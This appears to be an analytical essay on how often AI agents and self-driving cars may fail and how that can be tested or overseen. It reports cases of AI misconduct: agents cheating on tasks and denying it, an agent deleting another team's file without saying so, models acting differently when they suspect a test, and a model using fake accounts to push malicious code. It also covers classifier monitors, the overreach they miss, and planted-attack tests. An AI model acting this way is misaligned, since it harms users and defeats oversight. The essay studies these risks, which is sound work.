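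Google makes the same point about its own services, where a low, steady rate of failures and one complete outage can produce the same number of errors but affect the business very differently. HSE sets a separate limit for large accidents, and regards an industrial site's risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A site exactly at that limit, whose accident would kill 50 people, causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If 10,000 neighbours each faced the individual limit of 1 in 10,000, the average would be one death a year. On these figures, HSE is a hundred times stricter about deaths that happen in a single accident. It offers both limits as guidelines rather than rigid rules.

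Shared faults also weaken backups. Two checks that each miss one error in 1,000 will together miss one in a million if their misses are independent, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same errors. The FAA warns manufacturers that failures they assume to be independent may not be, and asks for specific studies of common causes. The same concern applies when one AI model reviews another's actions, since models with similar training may well miss the same errors.

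A shared fault is easier to fix than many separate ones because a developer can correct it everywhere with one update. But an update can also spread a new fault, so engineers often try a release on a small share of the traffic first. The tolerance for a widely used system should therefore limit both the average error rate and the harm that one fault can do before somebody stops it. An average of 100 errors a year could mean none for 99 years and then 10,000 in a day, and the system's record would look perfect until then.

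### What people accept

People judge a machine by more than its error rate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

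*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. In that case, surveys taken before a technology arrives will overstate how many failures the public will tolerate.

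It can be reasonable to react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to a person's, because a program's error is evidence about every copy of it, while a clerk's error is mostly evidence about that clerk. But this does not justify the choice of participants who had seen the algorithm do better overall and still bet on the person.

People also compare self-driving cars with their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) links what it calls "extreme safety demands" to algorithm aversion and to illusory superiority, the tendency to think oneself better than average. A driver who believes she has half the average risk will see a car that is 20% safer than average as 60% more dangerous than her own driving. If most drivers think this way, evidence that a car is safer than the average driver will persuade few of them.

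In public workshops for Britain's Department for Transport, people were more willing to hold self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent human driver once they understood that this was stricter than average driving. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed one.

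*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports about 1,000 survey responses on delegating 100 tasks to AI, from cleaning a house to medical diagnosis. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any task, and the most popular arrangement was for a person to lead and the AI to assist. Willingness to delegate rose most clearly with trust in the machine's ability and values. Surprisingly, it had no statistically significant correlation with perceived risk. Each task had only about ten responses, and the survey predates today's agents, so its results for particular tasks mean little now.

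*Assistant or Actor?*, the 2026 study of delegation regret, suggests a possible reason why risk matters less than expected. Its 20 students used the same agent to email a professor and to check which version of an assignment to submit. The researchers had classed the assignment as the higher-stakes task, but the students wanted to approve the agent's action first more strongly for the email, with an average rating of 4.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the assignment. The agent sent the email without showing it to them, but they could check its choice of file before submitting anything. This suggests that people object most to actions that are irreversible and visible to others, though the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. That objection has little to do with how often the agent is wrong, so a lower error rate would probably not remove it.

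### When the harm falls on someone else

Someone who takes a risk for their own benefit can reasonably decide how much to take. Google could set a lower reliability target for YouTube in 2006 because it wanted to add features quickly. Viewers who disliked the result could go elsewhere, but pedestrians can't opt out of the risk from other people's self-driving cars.

Comparing total deaths can hide who bears the risk. Suppose self-driving cars cut road deaths from 1,000 to 600 a year, but pedestrian deaths rise from 200 to 250. The overall balance of risks is clearly positive, but passengers gain convenience and safety at the expense of pedestrians. Under the Department for Transport's draft, vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group of road users. The draft leaves room for judgement about whether a 25% rise is disproportionate when total deaths fall by 40%.

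The German commission is stricter about how to program a car for an unavoidable crash. It thinks minimising the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. Such a rule is in everybody's interest before anyone knows who will be hit, much as a vaccination programme is in everybody's interest even though it harms a few people. That argument fails for the pedestrians in the example, because they can tell in advance that they will be worse off.

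HSE's limit for people who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. HSE also tells firms to count risks they move from one group to another. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous chemical in drums instead of one large tank. This makes the neighbours safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger, and the firm has to weigh the workers' added risk against the benefit to the neighbours.

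The question of who should choose the numbers remains. It is usually settled by a public decision, because requiring consent from each exposed person would give everyone a veto, and no road or chemical plant could operate. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, insisted that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk, and HSE later published its guidelines on nuclear risk. HSE based its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths on the danger from a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed that danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE then applied this political judgement about one place to others.

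The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement of principles. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so the standard will be easier to change than it was to set.

When a company lets an AI agent work on its live systems, the company itself usually decides how many bad outcomes are tolerable, if anyone does. Presumably nobody asked the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS how often they would accept a 30-hour outage.

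## Can a system be shown in advance to fail rarely enough?

Once a regulator or company has chosen a tolerable failure rate, someone has to show that the system meets it, preferably before the system can hurt anyone. The obvious method is to run the system many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but rarer ones take more runs to measure, and confirming the very low rates required in aviation would take too many runs to be practical.

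### Three divided by p

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a test that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials in a row without a failure. A tester who always follows this rule will pass a system with a failure rate of p or higher at most 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that a particular system that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below p.

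The shop owner who could accept one disaster in 18,500 actions would need to see about 55,000 actions without a disaster, which is feasible for software. For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

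Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Small improvements are much harder to establish, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to show that they were safer at all.

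Software engineers had run into this problem long before. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways around it in a 1993 paper on life-critical software and found none. They concluded that fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement in reliability also takes an infeasible amount of testing. Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, which would help a great deal if the versions failed independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written at two universities and ran a million tests on each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The only direct way to measure how often versions fail together is to test the combination, which takes as many hours as testing a single program to the same standard.

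Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by calculating how likely a system with no failures so far is to keep working. If a tester initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). After a million hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a second million, but only about a 1% chance of getting through the 90 million hours that a fleet of airliners might fly. This starting point is pessimistic, and someone who knows that the program is simple, or that a closely related program has worked for decades, can reasonably begin with more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but doubted that anyone could justify enough prior confidence for thousands of hours of testing to support a claim about a billion.

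These results assume that the program stays the same during and after the test, that the test conditions match the conditions of use, and that the testers notice every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, a test without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than the formula implies. Both papers show that testing can't establish that life-critical software is safe enough, not that the software is unsafe. Aviation regulators have in effect conceded this. DO-178C, the standard they accept for airborne software, requires the manufacturer to follow a demanding development process and assigns no failure rate to the program.

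### Waymo's 271 million miles

Self-driving cars now provide the best public test of this arithmetic. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

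| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Death alone | not published | not published | too few miles to tell |

The first three results are very unlikely to be due to chance, even for serious crashes, where the numbers are smallest. A system that averaged nine serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and even nine would be roughly 85% below the human figure. Pedestrian injury crashes were also 93% lower, so these results don't show passengers being made safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which caused 88 injury crashes against an expected 169 and now make up about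 half of the remaining injury crashes.

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on ordinary streets rather than freeways, and gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because these drivers are average, this comparison doesn't establish whether the cars meet Britain's proposed standard of a careful and competent driver, although a reduction this large makes it plausible. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The company also can't correct for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. People fail to report many crashes to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries, so the other two rows probably understate its advantage. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that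 federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

How Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers remains unsettled. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their test, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo has tried to address this by simulating fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but it can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a machine would make, because no human crash contains one.

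Waymo's total also pools every version of its software. The company reasonably argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that most of the miles are recent anyway because the fleet has grown. But a regulator who uses this record to decide about the next version is relying on an average of past ones.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification relies on proof instead of counting failures. An engineer describes in mathematical logic what a program does and states a property it should have, such as never reading memory outside its own allotment. The engineer, or increasingly an AI system, then writes a proof that the property holds for every possible input, however rare, and a small separate program checks each step.

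Formal verification used to be too laborious for all but a few critical programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. This changes what a principal can reasonably ask for, since such proofs may soon be routine.

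A proof guarantees only the exact property it states, however. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it does not show that the programs compute the right answer. A proof also relies on a description of the program's surroundings, so the guarantee no longer holds if the hardware behaves differently from that description.

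A proof shows only that a system has the stated property, which may not be the right one to require. For the retailer whose system issues refunds of up to $50, an engineer could prove that no refund ever exceeds that amount. The system could still pay the same customer $50 a thousand times, because nobody stated a limit per customer. Even after adding that limit, the engineer would have no proof that the refunds were sensible.

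In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define a reliable system as one that makes good decisions in all situations, and deliberately leave open what a good decision is. For example, a car should keep to its side of the road except when crossing over would avoid a crash. If an engineer turns the plain rule into logic, the car will obey it even when that causes a crash. To add the exception, the engineer has to define it precisely. They also distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds to escape an accident. A proof that the car never knowingly breaks the limit without good reason would not rule out speeding caused by a false belief. A false belief was also part of why Grigorev's agent deleted his database, since its file did not match what he thought it was deleting. Most of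 the standards that Fisher and colleagues surveyed contain little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty.

Formal verification therefore works much better for the limits placed on an AI agent than for its judgement. An engineer can state exactly which commands an access token permits and prove that no others get through. With such a proof, the agent at PocketOS could not have used a stray token to delete the company's database. But nobody can yet state in formal logic which results a principal would accept after seeing them, so no proof can rule out results that are authorised but unwelcome.

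### Safety cases

When counting and proof are not enough, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a broad claim, such as that a car poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix, and divide it into narrower claims until each can be supported by a test, a calculation or a proof. Waymo writes one for its cars before a release. A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, and critics can challenge its specific claims.

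But the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but it documented the belief that the aircraft was safe instead of testing it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that a careful analysis would have caught the danger.

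AI companies have started to make similar arguments about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. According to others, safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

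The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of them. Each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". This reasoning is sound if the lines of evidence fail for different reasons. If each would wrongly clear a badly misaligned model one time in five, and their errors were independent, all four would clear it one time in 625. But if there were a one-in-20 chance that a common cause misled all four, they would all clear it at least one time in 20. One such cause might be that models recognise tests and behave well in them, since most of what anyone knows about earlier models also comes from testing. Anthropic acknowledges, as a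 limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

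This agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds, because an argument from limited capability has to be made again for every new model and will eventually stop being true. It also needs tests hard enough to show where a model's abilities end. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to measure their abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

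Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's reviewers had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to keep it from competitors. That may well be a good reason, but the public still has to trust METR's account of evidence it can't see. This is better than trusting the developer alone but falls short of what a safety case is supposed to offer.

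### Why agents' test results may not carry over

All the assumptions behind the 3/p rule are harder to meet with AI agents. Developers replace models every few months, so the program rarely stays the same for long. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A principal who tested one of these Google models and then switched to another could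 misjudge the new model's cheating rate by a factor of two or more.

The tasks in a test also differ from the tasks in use. Gray Swan's figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so an agent could average 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating far more often than the average suggests. Testing more scenarios would help, but testers may still fail to imagine the dangerous one.

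Testers also don't reliably notice failures. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits of the same kind of tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and in 3.4% of successful ones. The models and denominators differ, so more thorough auditing doesn't explain the whole gap, but a tester relying on the earlier audits would have thought the problem negligible. Testers can't rely on asking the models, either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on similar tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

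Even a developer searching its own records can miss a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a batch that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

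Unlike a worn pump, an agent may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal states during automated behavioural audits, and in 43% of transcripts they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic reported these percentages but said little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

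The missing information affects whether the measured failure rate can be corrected. If the model never misbehaved in the 43% of transcripts where it suspected a test, the true failure rate would be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1/0.57), which a safety margin could cover. But if the model recognised tests mainly when the stakes seemed high, the audits would contain hardly any of the cases that a principal most needs to know about, and no multiplier would correct for their absence.

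There is already a dispute of this kind over an AISI test of hacking skills. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The test scores fit both explanations, which imply very different behaviour when the models are in use.

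Low-stakes tests still have some value. The inference in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is sensible as a warning. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore should not get access to a hospital's records. The reverse inference is much weaker, because rarely cheating on chores shows little about what an agent would do in an unfamiliar situation where it could gain more by cheating.

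### Gathering the evidence in use

Defenders of these systems reply that an operator doesn't need all the evidence before the first use. It can start small, watch closely and expand as the record grows. Waymo accumulated its miles this way, and no analysis in 2016 could have replaced them. The company also cites a RAND study in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

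Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast to expand. With no other evidence, an operator that doubles its total experience in the next stage has a 50% chance of seeing its first failure during that stage, while one that adds only 10% has about a 9% chance. An operator that stops at the first failure will suffer about one failure however bad the system is, provided that it notices the failure promptly and the fault does not cause failures everywhere at once.

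For self-driving cars, such a trial can be justified. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people will die during the 275 million miles needed to test them, but about three would also have died if people had driven the same distance. The trial adds deaths only if the cars are worse than people, and in that case the operator should find out sooner. The harm from a trial isn't offset in this way when the system does something that nobody did before, or when one failure could be a catastrophe. Starting small doesn't help much in those cases, as with the disaster in the shop example.

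Operators can gather some evidence without putting anyone at risk by recording a system's decisions without acting on them, then comparing them with those of the person doing the real work. This works well for a single choice, such as a dose of medicine. It is less informative about an agent that takes fifty steps in a row, because after the first disagreement the work follows the person's choice and nobody sees where the agent's would have led. Each expansion of the system's use can also bring new conditions, such as a city with snow, or a new version of the model, which make the earlier record only partly relevant. A model that behaved well because it had little opportunity to misbehave would also build up an excellent record in the early stages.

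The people who bear the risk of a trial are often not the ones who run it, and the operator keeps most of what it earns from what the trial teaches. An operator can reduce this unfairness by publishing its failures, as Waymo does, and by starting where mistakes are easiest to undo. Even a laboratory test can affect outsiders. In an AISI test, Mythos 5 pressured a developer who was not part of the experiment. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in such tests at the time but no longer is.

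## Does human approval keep people in control?

When nobody can show in advance that a system fails rarely enough, the usual fallback is to have a person approve its actions. This works only if the person notices a bad action among many good ones and knows enough to refuse it. Psychologists had reasons to doubt both conditions long before AI agents existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. It tends to fail in unusual conditions, which take more skill to handle than routine operation. But because the machine has been doing the routine work, the operator is out of practice and has only a rough idea of the plant's current state.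 Even a motivated person also can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned the job by doing it manually, which their successors would not have done. Programmers who start their careers with coding agents will presumably lack that experience too.

People also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It adds that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. An approval prompt always shows the agent's answer first, which may be part of why Grigorev let his agent delete his database.

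*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) argued that oversight rules can do harm when the oversight doesn't work. Governments often let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that an official reviews its output, and some laws require such review. If officials can't catch the algorithm's errors, the rule creates a false sense of security. The agency can then adopt a flawed system it might otherwise have had to reject, and avoid accountability for the results.

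The extent to which this is right depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful decisions a year and its reviewers catch 14. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the reviewers have prevented 14 harms. If it adopted the system only because someone promised a review, that promise led to the other 86 harms, minus any that officials would have caused without the system. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

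### 1,053 planted commands

Anthropic published evidence of this kind in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It had compared people with the classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

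The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

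If either the human tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the tester would have stopped six more.

The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of the 116 it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so a person is a weaker backup than the overall refusal rate of 13.6% suggests.

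Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue. After approving many routine requests, people stop reading them.

Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did well in it, and its customers can leave agents running longer if nobody has to answer prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so some may have approved a command to wipe a database because it threatened nothing they cared about. Developers guarding their own systems would probably refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look as reasonable as Grigorev's did.

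The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a careful owner would catch. The decline over a session is better evidence of fatigue, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. But those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, which could also explain the decline.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. These users had something at stake, which partly addresses the objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages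 apply only to flagged sessions, not to all sessions.

### Would fewer questions help?

An obvious response to fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guard programs, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second covers more actions, but by the 300th the reviewer is mostly clicking "approve". Figures from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough comparison. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions when fresh and 5% when tired, and the second guard always sends the reviewer the dangerous action. The first guard then does better if its five actions include the dangerous one at least 30% of the time.

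*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these seven. For other participants, a model approved eight actions automatically and left them to decide on the remaining ten, which included all seven excessive ones. They blocked 54% of the seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

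Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, so participants had a reason to keep reading. Their mistakes were also mild. Most of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had asked for the call.

A further group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, although Yan had expected that such rules might protect people better. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 on the spot. Some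 participants in this group joined after random assignment had ended. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only difference that remained significant was that this group blocked fewer excessive actions than the group asked to approve every action. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

### What gets past the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the classifier worked at that time. It received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to get a command approved. A fast first check leaned towards blocking, and a slower second check reviewed whatever the first had flagged.

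This process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 17% also isn't directly comparable with the testers' 86%, because the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had already caught some of them.

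In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, on deliberately ambiguous requests, automatic reviewers allowed most actions that exceeded the intended scope, usually where nobody had stated the limit.

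Anthropic has also arranged for outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That result reveals little about the classifier, however, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the latest models even with all permission checks switched off.

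The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but noted that 11% of the planted commands would still have run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

### When a second system gives the approval

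Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). So unless users change the setting, a classifier gives the approvals that they used to give. Users have in effect approved a policy of letting the classifier decide, and have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. But if the classifier wrongly allows an action, Claude Code goes ahead without asking anyone.

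Going by the experiment, users lose little from this, since only six of the 1,053 commands needed a person to stop them. The classifier also adds a check for the many users who had no working one. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

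Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for developers who read every command. The agent and the classifier are also both Claude models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The new default gives Anthropic more say over what counts as permission, because the company writes the classifier's basic instructions. Users can add their own rules about what is trusted or forbidden, but presumably most keep the defaults.

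People who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions run without approval but also interrupted their agents more often. This is a sensible use of attention if users interrupt at the right moments, but the data can't show whether they do.

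### Single prompts and whole plans

People examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A single command often makes sense only in the context of the many commands before it, while a plan comes at a natural pause in the work and describes what the agent intends to achieve, so users can compare it with what they wanted.

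These figures show that people engage with plans, but they don't measure whether people catch dangers in them. A user may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach, and a 3% rejection rate for single commands would be right if 3% of them were bad. Repeating the experiment with a dangerous step planted in each plan would better test this.

Agents also depart from accepted plans, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Checkpoints along the way would help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, where one early error may force them to start again. This preference does not show that people catch more errors at checkpoints.

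### What developers check

Developers seem to review the code that agents write much more carefully than the actions agents take while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference.

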